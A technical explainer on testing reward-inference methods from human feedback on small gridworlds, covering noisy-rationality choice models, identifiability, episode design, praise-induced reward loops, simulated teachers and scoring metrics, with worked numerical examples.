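# Testing reward inference from human feedback on small gridworlds

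## Reward inference and why it is tested on small grids

Reward inference, also called reward learning, means estimating what a person wants from their feedback. The feedback might be a choice between two routes, a corrected path, a demonstration or a press of the off switch. The estimate is a reward function, which assigns a number to each move an agent makes. The agent then acts to collect as much reward as it can.

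Researchers infer reward functions because they are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver weighs following distance, speed, lane position, the kerb and pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could state the weights with confidence. The best-known use of the idea today is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward defined by people's judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes its role in training large language models as decisive.

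Researchers can't easily check whether an inference method works in such settings, because nobody knows exactly what the person wanted. They therefore often test on a gridworld, a map of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time, usually towards a goal and away from hazards. Squares or moves carry rewards or penalties.

### The grid as a decision problem

A gridworld is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. On the simplest grids, it is just the agent's square. The *actions* are usually moves in the four compass directions. The *dynamics* are the rules for how actions change the state, and they can include chance. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, an action failed 30% of the time and produced a random move instead. The *reward function*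 assigns a number r(s, a) to taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so if an agent has to fetch a parcel before delivering it, the state must include whether it is carrying the parcel.

In a simple example map, the start and the goal are in the same row, four moves apart, and the first two squares after the start are grass. Each move has a reward of −1, and the episode ends at the goal. The straight path takes 4 moves, and the detour around the grass takes 6 (one up, four along, one down). The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode. If grass has no extra penalty, the return is −4 for the straight path and −6 for the detour.

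Many formulations discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the two returns become about −3.4 and −4.7, and the gap between the routes shrinks from 2 to about 1.2. Abbeel and Ng set γ = 0.99 on a grid 128 squares wide, which made the agent's effective horizon roughly the size of the map. The grass example is short enough that it doesn't need discounting.

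A *policy* π is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V^π(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q in every state, and V\* and Q\* are the values under that policy. Suppose each grass square adds −3 to the usual reward of −1. At the start, Q\* is −6 for moving up and −9 for moving onto the grass. The whole grass route has a return of −10, but an agent on the first grass square does best to step off it, which makes the return 1 higher.

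### Feedback as a choice among options

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed one way to interpret very different kinds of feedback. The learner treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and translates each option into agent behaviour whose reward it can compute.

A *comparison* is the easiest kind of feedback to treat as a choice among options, because the options are explicit: the person sees two stretches of behaviour and picks one. In a *demonstration*, the person shows the agent what to do, and the options are all the routes the person could have shown. A *correction* is a push or an edit. When someone pushes a robot off its course, Jeon and colleagues take the options to be all the available pushes. They convert each push into a new path by bending the robot's original path smoothly through the new point while keeping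 both ends fixed. On a grid, it is simpler to let the person redraw the path and treat the correction as a comparison in which the new path is better than the old one.

Stopping the agent gives information about the reward because the person could have left the agent alone. Jeon and colleagues treat pressing the off switch as choosing the path so far followed by standing still for the remaining time. If the person does nothing, they treat that as choosing the path the agent was about to take. They fit spoken instructions, praise and punishment into the same scheme, and even the state of a room. For example, if a carpet lies on the short way to a goal and is still pristine, people have presumably been walking round it.

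What a learner can infer depends heavily on the options the person chose from, as an example from Jeon and colleagues shows. On a gridworld with a rug, the unknown reward has three weights, for going on the rug, for getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. A comparison between two routes that both end at the goal rules out every reward function on which the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of the same route does give information about the goal, because the options now include routes that never reach it. But nobody observes the options behind a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can make the inference wrong. For example, a person with a false belief about the dynamics might walk over the grass because they think the detour is a dead end. A learner that counts the detour among their options will conclude that they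 do not mind grass.

Kaufmann and colleagues list further problems with demonstrations. Demonstrations generally do not determine the reward robustly, and they require someone who can do the task well. The learner also struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging behaviour is much easier than producing it, which is one reason comparisons have become so common.

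### Noisy rationality

People make mistakes, so a learner needs a model of how reliably they choose. The usual one is noisy rationality: people choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with the option's value. If R(c) is the return of the behaviour that option c stands for, then

P(person chooses c) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random; as β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option. Psychologists and economists have long used the same rule. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from a picture of someone who settles for good enough: the person's choices fall short of the best by some margin on average, and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin means a lower β.

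With two options, the probability of choosing each one depends, for a given β, only on the difference in their returns. If each step has a reward of −1, someone with β = 1 picks a route that is two steps shorter 88% of the time, and someone with β = 0.1 picks it 55% of the time. β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability the same.

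Suppose a person compares the two routes on the grass map and chooses the 6-step detour. The learner has two candidate reward functions, one in which grass is neutral and one in which each grass square carries an extra penalty of 3.

| Reward function | Return, detour | Return, across grass | P(detour) at β = 1 | P(detour) at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is neutral | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
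| Each grass square costs 3 more | −6 | −10 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its prior belief in each reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the learner starts from even odds and assumes β = 1, its belief that grass carries a penalty rises to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 0.89. If it assumes β = 0.1, the same choice raises the belief only to 0.57, and the learner would need eight such independent choices in a row to pass 0.89.

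A learner that assumes a high β learns faster, but the person's mistakes also mislead it more. If a person who minds the grass clicks on the wrong route, the learner's belief that they mind it falls from 0.5 to 0.02 with β = 1, but only to 0.42 with β = 0.1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise anyone without a good estimate of β to err on the low side.

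Even if the person chooses perfectly (β goes to infinity), taking the detour shows only that it is at least as good as crossing the grass, so each grass square has an extra penalty of at least 1. Penalties of 3 and 30 both fit. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) made a central issue of this problem, which they called degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. An experimenter can narrow the range with more maps, lengthening the detour until the person crosses the grass. Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* from a given kind of feedback if an unlimited amount of that feedback would determine it well enough to recover the best policies.

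### Segments, stops and single moves

Experimenters often show people short stretches of behaviour, called *segments*, rather than whole episodes. The simplest way to extend the formula is to give each segment its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it:

P(A over B) = exp(β · Σ_A r) / [exp(β · Σ_A r) + exp(β · Σ_B r)]

Σ_A r adds up r(s, a) over the moves in segment A, and Σ_B r does the same for B. Neither sum counts anything before or after its segment. Two three-move segments on plain ground, one heading for the goal and the other heading away from it, both have a partial return of −3, so the formula predicts that they are equally likely to be preferred at every β. A person who cares about reaching the goal would surely prefer the first. Another measure, segment regret, distinguishes the two because it counts how much return the choices in a segment give up compared with the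 best possible ones.

Ghosal and colleagues' model of stopping also uses partial returns. The person sees the agent's planned path and picks the moment to end the episode, and the value of stopping at that moment is the reward collected up to then. On the grass map as it stands, the model predicts that a rational person would stop the agent at once, because every further move has a negative reward and reaching the goal adds no reward. An experimenter who wants to study stopping therefore has to put a positive reward on the goal. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the stopped agent stands still until time runs out, so the prediction depends instead on the reward for standing still.

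For demonstrations, the sum in the denominator runs over every possible route. With four actions available at each move, there are 4,096 possible sequences of six moves and about a trillion of twenty. Ghosal and colleagues treat a demonstration as a series of separate choices, one per move, and score each action with a version of Q that assumes the person's later choices will also be noisy. The learner then needs one table of values rather than a list of routes. This also suits grids where the agent slips, because the demonstrator can't choose a route in advance and has to choose each move based on where the last one ended.

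### Why a grid suits the test

On a grid, the experimenter can choose an *assigned reward*, teach it to the participants, hide it from the learning method and then use it to score what the method has learned. This would be hard to do with driving, because participants already have their own views on lane changes. The natural score is *lost return*, which is how much return, measured by the assigned reward, is given up by acting on the learned reward. This is better than measuring the numerical distance between the two reward functions, because quite different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their algorithm finds a policy nearly as good as the expert's, but not that it recovers the expert's reward function. An assigned reward also lets the experimenter measure β, by asking people to give feedback according to that reward and seeing how often they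 choose well. Ghosal and colleagues did this with four reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each.

The best policy on a small grid can be computed exactly, so the return that a learned policy gives up can be measured exactly too. The standard method, value iteration, starts with a value of 0 in every square. It then repeatedly replaces each square's value with the reward of the best move plus the value of the square that move leads to. On a map without slips where every move has a reward of −1, squares one move from the goal have their final value after one sweep, squares two moves away after two, and a 5 × 5 map with the goal in one corner is finished after eight. Abbeel and Ng used this method to solve a 128 × 128 grid, which has more than 16,000 squares. The inference can also be exact. Ghosal and colleagues let the reward depend on the colour of each square, limited the possible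 rewards to 1,000 candidates and updated the belief in each one. If a method does badly under these conditions, the cause is the method or the feedback, not an error in planning or approximation.

That advantage disappears quickly outside the grid. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tested one method on a gridworld and then on a language model learning to call arithmetic tools. On the grid, they could score the learned reward directly against the known best policy. For the language model, they judged that an extra round of training would make such a score less clear, so they counted how often the learned reward was higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one.

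Grids are also easy for participants to understand. The rules fit in a few sentences: there are four moves, each kind of square carries a penalty, and the task ends at the goal. A newcomer should be able to learn them in minutes, but the experimenter still has to check that they did. Someone who has misunderstood the task gives feedback about a different reward function, and the experimenter then wrongly blames the method for the resulting errors.

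Finally, an experimenter can change one thing on a grid and keep everything else the same. Kim and colleagues tested whether a learner can recover the right reward from demonstrators who are all poor, but in different ways. They put 20 portals on a 20 × 20 grid and computed up to 20 demonstrators, each moving as if only one portal existed. Adding demonstrators covered more of the map without changing the quality of each one. With real people, it would be very hard to vary coverage while keeping quality fixed.

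Kim and colleagues scored each learned reward by how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under that reward, so lower scores are better. Over 20 random maps, a learner that assumed noisy rationality with β = 1 barely improved, from 0.564 with one demonstrator to 0.550 with twenty. Their method, which assumes only that each demonstrator falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount, improved from 0.389 to 0.043. The demonstrators' errors came from ignorance rather than noise, and a noisy-rationality learner tends to give high reward to whatever it sees often, including mistakes. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it needs a limit on how bad each demonstrator is, and an experimenter working with real people may not have one.

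### From the first grids to current ones

Ghosal and colleagues trace the idea of recovering an objective from optimal behaviour to work on control theory in 1964. Ng and Russell brought it into artificial intelligence in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's public re-implementation of their work, describes the first test as a 5 × 5 grid with the start in the lower left corner, the goal in the upper right and a 30% chance that a move goes in a random direction. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng kept the 30% chance of a random move but used a larger map, divided into 64 blocks, of which only a few carried any reward. Their expert demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy. Researchers soon replaced the assumption of perfect behaviour with noisy rationality, then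 began to use comparisons and other feedback as well as demonstrations. They also began to include human participants alongside computed experts. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, ran simulations on grids and then a user study with human feedback.

Researchers still use small grids to study new questions. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses a 4 × 4 grid where the agent sometimes slips. The agent has to repeatedly visit a pick-up point and then a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Rewards on squares alone cannot express this task, so the learner also has to infer its hidden stages. The learner recovered the correct stages and the role of every square, up to a change of names, from the expert's behaviour over histories of up to nine steps.

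Even a grid of sixteen squares strained the computer. On a second task, patrolling four rooms in order, the exhaustive version of the method had to store more than 414 million pairs of histories, which took about 25 gigabytes. A version that queried only the most informative pairs needed less than 1% of that. Shehab and colleagues leave open how the approach would scale to richer robotic tasks. Their expert was a computed policy, as were Kim and colleagues' demonstrators, and neither group collected human feedback in its grid experiment.

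## Designing the grid: cliffs, goals, slips and rewards

### Layout and hazards

A map can test a reward function only if its routes differ in something the function rewards or penalizes. The standard small example is cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* describes a map 4 squares high and 12 wide, with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The ten squares between them are the cliff. An ordinary move gives a reward of −1. A fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode ends only at the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

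The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff (one move up, eleven across, one down) and has a return of −13. The route through the top row takes 17 moves. If every move goes where the agent intends, the agent can follow the edge without risk, so the shortest route is the best policy. If moves can go wrong, the cliff gives the designer a trade-off between a short, risky route and a long, safe one.

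In the textbook, moves go wrong because the agents are still learning and pick a random direction 10% of the time. That gives a 2.5% chance of stepping off from each edge square, or about 22% over all ten. Each fall loses 100 points, so the edge route loses more than 20 points on average and saves only four moves. The textbook compares two learning algorithms on this map, with the same rewards. Q-learning values each move as if all later moves will be the best available, so it learns the edge route and keeps falling off. Sarsa values each move by how the agent actually behaves, including its random moves, so it learns a longer route away from the edge.

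The same ambiguity affects feedback from people. Someone who prefers the long route might hate the cliff, or might mildly dislike it and expect the agent to slip a lot.

### Step costs and goal rewards

The penalty for each step is the unit for measuring how much the person likes or dislikes everything else on the map, as with the detour around the grass. If steps carry no penalty and there is no discounting, a detour doesn't lower the total reward, so taking it shows that the person dislikes the square but not how much.

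The reward at the goal determines whether the agent should go there at all. With +10 at the goal and −1 per move, a goal more than ten moves away isn't worth reaching if the agent can stand still without penalty. A larger goal reward also makes a fatal fall worse, because an agent that falls never collects it.

Cliff walking gives no reward for reaching the goal. The agent heads there because each move is penalized and only reaching the goal ends the episode. An agent could also seek the goal because it is rewarded for arriving, and on a map with a single exit both reasons produce the same route. Adding a bad exit distinguishes them. If a pit also ends the episode and the only reward is −1 per move, an agent two moves from the pit and ten from the goal does best to enter the pit.

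### How often the agent slips

Suppose each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and falling into a hole adds −100 and ends the episode. The short route takes four moves and crosses one square from which the agent slips into the hole with probability p. A detour takes six moves and is safe. The detour has a return of 10 − 6 = 4, and the short route has a return of 6 if nothing goes wrong. A fall replaces +10 with −100, so it costs 110 points. (It also saves any moves still to come, but on this map that is only a point or two.) The expected return of the short route is therefore about 6 − 110p, and the detour is better when

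110p > 2, which means p > 2/110 ≈ 0.018.

The detour is the better route once the chance of slipping passes about 2%. When that chance is one in three, the risk of slipping lowers the expected score by about 37 points, compared with 2 for the detour.

The threshold is the number of extra moves divided by the penalty for a fall, so a designer can raise it by lengthening the detour or reducing the penalty. If a slip is a move in a random direction, as on Abbeel and Ng's grid, and the hole is on one side of the path, only a quarter of slips end in the hole. The threshold for slipping then rises to about 7%. A longer edge lowers the threshold. With ten risky squares in a row, a chance of about 0.2% per square makes the detour better, so a map like the textbook's can test only very small slip chances unless the safe route is much longer.

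A designer can use these numbers to choose maps on which rival hypotheses predict different routes. Suppose the designer wants to know whether a person treats the hole as −100 or as −10. If it is −10, a fall lowers the return by 20 points and the threshold is 10%. The table gives the probability that a noisily rational person chooses the detour, assuming they know the slip chance and compare expected returns.

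| Chance of slipping | Cost of the risk (hole −100 / hole −10) | P(detour) at β = 1 | P(detour) at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 / 0.2 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| 5% | 5.5 / 1.0 | 0.97 / 0.27 | 0.59 / 0.48 |
| One in three | 36.7 / 6.7 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.61 |

For reliable people (β = 1), the 5% map is the right choice. It is the only one of the three on which the best route depends on the hypothesis, so a few answers should be enough to tell the hypotheses apart. On the one-in-three map, almost everybody takes the detour whatever they think of the hole.

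For unreliable people (β = 0.1), the better map is instead the one with a one-in-three chance of slipping. The 5% map hardly separates the hypotheses, while on the one-in-three map people take the detour 97% of the time under one hypothesis and 61% under the other. Because the detour is the better route under both, a designer who compared only the best routes would reject the one-in-three map. It is safer to compute the choice probabilities at a plausible β before fixing the slip chance, perhaps after a pilot that measures β.

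All of this assumes that people know how often the agent slips. Someone who thinks it never slips will choose the short route however bad they think the hole is.

### When an episode ends

On most goal-based grids, a quick agent has a shorter episode than a slow one, so the best behaviour depends on whether the reward for an ordinary move is above or below zero. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons between segments of equal length give no information about the sign of that reward if people judge segments by partial return.

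The proof takes one line. Add a constant c to the reward for every move. The partial return of a segment with n moves rises by cn, and if both segments have n moves, the difference between them stays the same:

(Σ_A r + cn) − (Σ_B r + cn) = Σ_A r − Σ_B r

Noisy rationality depends only on this difference, so every choice probability stays the same at every β, and more data cannot help. But on a map where each move has a reward of −1 and nothing else carries a reward, adding 2 to each move's reward makes it +1, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal.

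A goal reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On the map with the hole, adding 2 to every move makes an ordinary move worth +1 and the final move into the goal worth +11. Without discounting, an agent that can wander safely for ever should do so. With γ = 0.99, wandering for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent still avoids the goal. With γ = 0.9, wandering is worth only 10, less than the 11 for entering the goal, so the agent enters. The choice of γ, even if made for convenience, may therefore determine whether the learned reward looks like a success.

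This problem has occurred in experiments. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) used an 8 × 8 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. A simulated teacher always preferred the path that stayed closer to the goal on average. After 40 comparisons of eight-move paths, an established preference-learning algorithm called PEBBLE gave higher rewards to squares nearer the goal, but the rewards were positive everywhere. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, PEBBLE produced the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues found a similar problem on grids where episodes could end early. With both simulated and human preferences, learning from partial return did catastrophically badly until they added a workaround.

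There are several ways to fix the constant, each with a drawback. Forcing rewards to be negative works if the goal is the only exit, but if the map also has a pit, jumping in can become the best policy. Comparing whole routes of different lengths also works, because a four-move route beats a six-move route at −1 per move but loses to it at +1. A third option is to pad segments that reach the goal early with empty steps whose reward the learner must keep at 0, so that a constant no longer cancels, but this requires enough segments that reach the goal.

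Many experimenters instead give every episode the same length, so that adding a constant to the reward changes every return by the same amount and leaves the best policy the same. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why fixed lengths are so common, including in robotic simulators. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, use fixed-length episodes with a single score at the end, on a scale with several levels. The score can reflect things that no single square reveals, such as the order in which the agent did two jobs. They tested the method on simulated grids, not with people. With a fixed length, the designer must also decide what happens after the agent reaches the goal. If standing on the goal has a reward of 0 and every other move has a reward of −1, arriving sooner gives a higher return. If standing there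 also has a reward of −1, and arriving adds a one-off bonus, the agent gets the same return whenever it arrives before the end.

Segment regret avoids the problem in a different way. For a segment on a map without slips, it is

regret = V\*(first state) − [partial return + V\*(last state)]

At −1 per move, a three-move segment straight towards the goal has a regret of 0. A three-move segment straight away from it has a regret of 6, because the agent wastes three moves and needs three more to get back. Adding a constant to the rewards changes the regrets if it changes which moves are best. Knox and colleagues prove that a reward function is identifiable from unlimited comparisons when people judge by regret. Their proof does not establish whether people do judge this way.

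### Judging outcomes and judging choices

In Knox and colleagues' second counterexample, the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss always gives a reward of −10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action has an expected reward of +0.5 and is the better choice. If a win is worth 9, its expected reward is −0.5, so the safe action is better.

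If people compare single moves by partial return and make no errors, they prefer a win to the safe move and the safe move to a loss. Their preferences are the same whether the win is worth 11 or 9, so a learner cannot tell which action is best. The comparisons give the order of the outcomes but not the differences in reward between them, and the value of a gamble depends on those differences.

Unlike the constant, this gap closes when people make mistakes, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two outcomes are. How much this helps depends on β. At β = 1, a person wrongly prefers the safe move to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9, which is more comparisons than any experimenter will collect. At β = 0.1, the person picks the win 75% of the time if it is worth 11 and 71% if it is worth 9, and several hundred answers to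 that single question could be enough to distinguish the two values. So a learner could find out more from a less reliable person, provided that the mistakes follow the formula.

The same thing happens on the map with the hole. If people see finished routes, they prefer four safe moves to six, and six safe moves to a fall. A perfectly reliable person gives this order whether falling in the hole scores −100 or −10, and whether the agent slips once in a thousand walks or once in three. The answers therefore don't show whether the agent should take the short route. To find out, the experimenter has to ask about the choice before its outcome is known, for example by stopping the agent in front of the risky square and asking which way it should go.

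Judging by regret would also solve this. With a win worth 11, both outcomes of the risky action have zero regret, so both rank above the safe move, even the loss. With a win worth 9, the safe move ranks above both. But this relies on the strong assumption that people approve of a good decision even when it ends badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the wording of the question influence which they do. An experimenter who puts slips on a grid should therefore decide which judgement to ask for and say so in the instructions.

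Segments can also be too short to contain the trade-off. Knox and colleagues give a version that doesn't involve chance. For example, an agent might choose between a direct exit with a penalty of 10 and a detour of two moves. If each detour move has a penalty of 4, the detour is better, with a total penalty of 8. If each has a penalty of 6, the detour is worse, with a total of 12. A person who compares single moves without error prefers a detour move to the direct exit in both cases, so their answers don't show which route is better. Comparing the two complete routes would show this.

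### Praise, punishment and loops

A learner can get the constant wrong, but people can also supply the wrong constant when they train an agent with praise and punishment and the agent treats that feedback as reward.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had people recruited online teach an on-screen robot to find water as fast as possible. The grid had 30 squares, and its walls made the shortest path 19 moves long. Trainers pressed one key for reward and another for punishment, which the software counted as +1 and −1 and credited to the moves just before. The software learned to predict the reward for each move, and the robot planned to collect as much reward as it could. The grid was small enough for the software to sweep through every square about 40 times per move. The robot therefore acted almost perfectly on the feedback it had, so Knox and Stone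 could attribute failures to its objective.

They gave different groups of seven to ten trainers robots with different discount factors, from 0 to 1, and stopped after five arrivals at the goal or 300 moves. The robots that ignored the future (γ = 0) did best, and success fell as γ rose because the robots could gain reward by moving in loops. Under the rewards learned from 35 of the 42 trainers, the robot could follow some loop back to its starting square and receive a positive total reward. At γ = 1, a robot that circles forever collects unlimited reward, while reaching the goal ends the episode and prevents it from collecting more. A bigger reward at the goal doesn't help, because the total from the loop eventually exceeds any finite amount. Even at γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per move gives a total discounted reward of about 50.

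Loops are common because people like to praise. Two thirds of Knox and Stone's trainers gave more reward than punishment. In two earlier data sets, from Tetris and a task of driving a car up a hill, 45 of 46 trainers did, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. But half of the trainers who mostly punished also created a loop.

A smaller grid makes the mechanism easy to follow. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used a 3 × 3 map on which a virtual dog should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the upper right corner, staying out of a garden that fills the other four squares. If a trainer gives +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one, walking straight home takes four moves and earns 4. The dog can instead go up twice and right once (+3), down twice through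 the garden (−2), and left to where it started (+1). That lap earns 2, and the dog can repeat it. Even with a limit of ten moves, the dog earns more by doing one lap before walking home (6) than by going straight there (4).

Ho and colleagues showed people all 24 moves a dog could make on the map and asked for a response to each, on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. When the responses were coded from −1 to +1, those for the six-move lap added up to +1.20 on average. To check that the coding hadn't created the loops, they also asked people which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would enjoy overall. Of the 39 people, 36 had set up at least one loop that, by their own answers, a dog would want to repeat.

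People created loops in different ways. One group of 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, whichever way it was walking, so it could earn praise by stepping back and forth.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to communicate. A trainer who gives a dog a treat means "that was the right move" and expects the dog to work out the intended route. Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which 180 people each trained one of six learning programs over ten rounds. Four of the programs tried to maximise the feedback, and two treated it as a sign of which moves were correct. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only these two reliably learned to enter the house. The others collected praise on the path and stayed outside. All six could learn the task, because in simulations a teacher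 who rewarded arrival and punished detours trained them all. People did not reduce their praise for the programs that exploited it.

The two studies differ on this last point. Knox and Stone assigned trainers at random. Most trainers gave more punishment than reward when γ was 0.99 or 1, while all gave more reward than punishment when γ was 0. So some people respond to a robot that circles. One trainer remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. The sessions were up to three times as long as those of Ho and colleagues, which may have given people more time to notice the circling, but the groups were small and the interfaces differed in many ways. In both studies, people adapted too little to solve the problem for most learners that planned far ahead.

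People also give less praise as good behavior continues. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, the dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of people's feedback. After two perfect days the lap was still worth +0.67 on average, but after seven it was worth +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. An inference method that treats early and late praise as samples of one fixed reward function will misinterpret this decline, because the trainer still wants the same behavior.

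### Ways out of the loop

One remedy is to set γ = 0, so that the agent makes the move it expects to earn the most praise. This worked best on Knox and Stone's original grid. But the agent then learns only a list of good moves, and the trainer has to teach every part of the map.

Knox and Stone's other remedy was to remove the end of the episode. When the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start and continued to earn reward. Adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't change the best policy in such a task, which is also why fixed-length episodes are safe. In this version, with 20 to 23 trainers per group, success was similar at every γ below 1.

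The robots that planned ahead had also learned more about the goal. Of the 19 that people trained successfully at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten test squares off the usual path. When Knox and Stone blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way, and none of the robots with γ below 0.9 did. This is some evidence that people's feedback can teach a goal as well as a route, although the robots with a high γ may have had more experience of the other squares during training.

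A trainer could also break the loops by giving only punishment, so the robot hurries to the exit. To test this shortcut, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. In the version with episodes, constant punishment now sends the robot into the pit repeatedly. The grid is a much better test because the trainer has to distinguish good moves from bad ones. Even with the pit, removing the end of the episode helped significantly more robots reach the goal ten times with the same planning method.

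In the version of the pit experiment with episodes, a weaker planner, which mainly updated squares near the robot, did better than the near-perfect one. Knox and Stone think the weaker planner was less likely to find the loops. This matters when comparing algorithms, because a bad objective can look acceptable when the agent is bad at pursuing it. The experimenter can rule this out on a grid small enough to solve exactly.

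The safest reading of these studies is that reward inference should treat praise like comparisons and corrections, as evidence about which move the person thinks is right. A trainer can signal "right" and "wrong" equally well with +1 and −1 or with +2 and 0. But an agent that adds up the numbers will behave very differently under the two scales if it can prolong the task.

### A checklist for judging a grid

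- Write down the rival hypotheses and solve the map under each. If the best routes agree, check whether the choice probabilities still differ at a realistic β, and change the map if they don't.
- Convert the slip chance into the chance of entering the hazard over a whole route. Then compare the expected loss with the cost of the detour.
- Change the hazard penalty and the slip chance a little and solve again. If the best route flips, small misunderstandings by participants could flip it too.
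- Include a bad way for the episode to end, preferably closer than the goal, so that an agent that only wants to finish fails visibly. The delivery grid of Knox and colleagues, for instance, can end at a destination or at a sheep.
- Add a constant to every move and solve the map once more. If the best policy changes, find the part of the feedback that fixes the constant. If there isn't one, make all episodes equally long or compare complete routes of different lengths.
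- Look for loops in the learned reward by running value iteration without discounting. If the value of some square keeps rising with every sweep, the agent can profit from never finishing.
- Make segments long enough to contain the trade-off, including the whole detour.
- Where the agent can slip, decide whether participants should judge the decision or its outcome, and choose what they see accordingly.
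- Report γ, the time limit and what happens after arrival, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable values.

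## Testing a method on simulated people and scoring what it learns

An experimenter can try an inference method on simulated people before recruiting real ones. A simulated person is a program that produces feedback from a reward function and a chosen model of human error. It can answer thousands of questions overnight, and the experimenter knows which reward function produced the answers.

### The test loop

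1. Fix an assigned reward and hide it from the learning method.
2. Generate feedback. The program works out the value of each option under the assigned reward and draws a choice, usually by noisy rationality. In *MAVRL* (2026), for example, simulated people compare ten-move segments of grid behaviour with β set to 5.
3. Infer a reward function from the feedback.
4. Plan with the learned reward. On a small grid, value iteration does this exactly.
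5. Score the resulting policy under the assigned reward. Under the learned reward it would always look perfect.

In another example on the grass map, the assigned reward puts an extra penalty of 3 on each grass square. The simulated person is noisy and happens to pick the route across the grass. After this mistake, a learner that assumes β = 1 assigns only a 2% probability to the person minding grass, as calculated earlier. Its average estimate of the penalty is 0.06 per square, so the planner crosses the grass. That route has a return of −10 under the assigned reward, compared with −6 for the detour.

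A learner that assumes β = 0.1 is still 42% sure. Its average penalty is about 1.27 per grass square, which makes crossing two of them worse than making two extra moves, so the planner takes the detour and loses nothing. The result of one run like this depends heavily on luck, so experimenters repeat the loop over many assigned rewards, maps and random draws.

### Scoring formulas

Lost return is simply the best return minus the learned policy's return. Normalised return puts the same comparison on a fixed scale, again under the assigned reward:

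normalised return = (learned − random) / (best − random)

Here "random" is the return of an agent that picks its moves at random. If the best policy has a return of 40, the random agent −20 and the learned policy 34, the normalised return is 54/60 = 0.9 and the lost return is 6. A normalised return of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random. Ghosal and colleagues report 1 minus the normalised return and call it normalised regret.

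Normalised return allows comparisons between maps with different reward scales. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the normalised return at 0.9 but raises the lost return from 6 to 60. However, normalised return depends on how badly a random agent does. If the designer adds a cliff that lowers the random return to −960, the same learned policy's score rises from 0.9 to 994/1,000, or 0.994, even though the method has not improved. On a map where a random agent does almost as well as the best policy, the denominator is close to zero, so small differences in return cause large changes in the score. Reporting the normalised return, lost return and random return together is safer.

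Some studies divide the learned return by the best return, which gives 0.85 in the example. If episodes have a fixed length, adding a constant to the reward could raise every return by 100 without changing anyone's behaviour, yet the ratio would rise to 134/140, or 0.96.

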